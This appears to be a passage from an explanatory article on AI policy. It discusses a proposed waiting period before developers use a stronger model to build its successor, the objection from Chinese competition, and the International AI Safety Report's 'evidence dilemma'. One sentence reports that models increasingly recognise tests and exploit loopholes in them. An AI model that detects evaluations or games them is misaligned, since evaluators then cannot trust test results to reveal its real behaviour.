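**A common waiting period** lowers the value of the lead a firm gives up. Amodei's version would begin before a developer uses a stronger model to help build its successor, so it need not delay sales of the stronger model. It would stop a developer from using a small lead in AI research to gain a larger one. It would be hard to enforce because outsiders cannot see how a company uses a model internally unless evaluators have access.

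The wait could also slow useful work. With two such leaps a year, waits of 60 to 90 days would total four to six months, though other research could continue. If a delay postpones medicines or defences against cyberattacks, it harms the people who would have benefited from them. The wait is worthwhile only if developers and evaluators use the time to find or fix something serious.

Foreign competition is the hardest objection to answer. A US law could stop American companies from overtaking one another during the wait, but Chinese developers could keep working. After meeting President Xi Jinping in September, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot". A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up little of the lead if it is that large, but much of it if it is only four or five months. Trump and Xi agreed to share information about AI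 dangers, but they did not agree to a joint waiting period.

### When should governments act?

Governments also have to decide how long to wait for evidence before they act. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Acting too early can entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. Testing models before release may not resolve the dilemma, because models now more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

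Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary, although 12 companies published or updated their safety frameworks in 2025. That year, several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Developers can therefore respond to a suspected danger without withholding a product.

The report also warns that failures can erode trust and slow the adoption of AI. If so, developers as a group have a commercial reason to prevent them, but each would still be tempted to let the others pay. This is only indirect evidence about what a company loses by waiting, because Bengio and colleagues reviewed existing research instead of comparing early and late releases. They make no policy recommendations, and they published in February 2026, before OpenAI's pauses and the proposals that followed.
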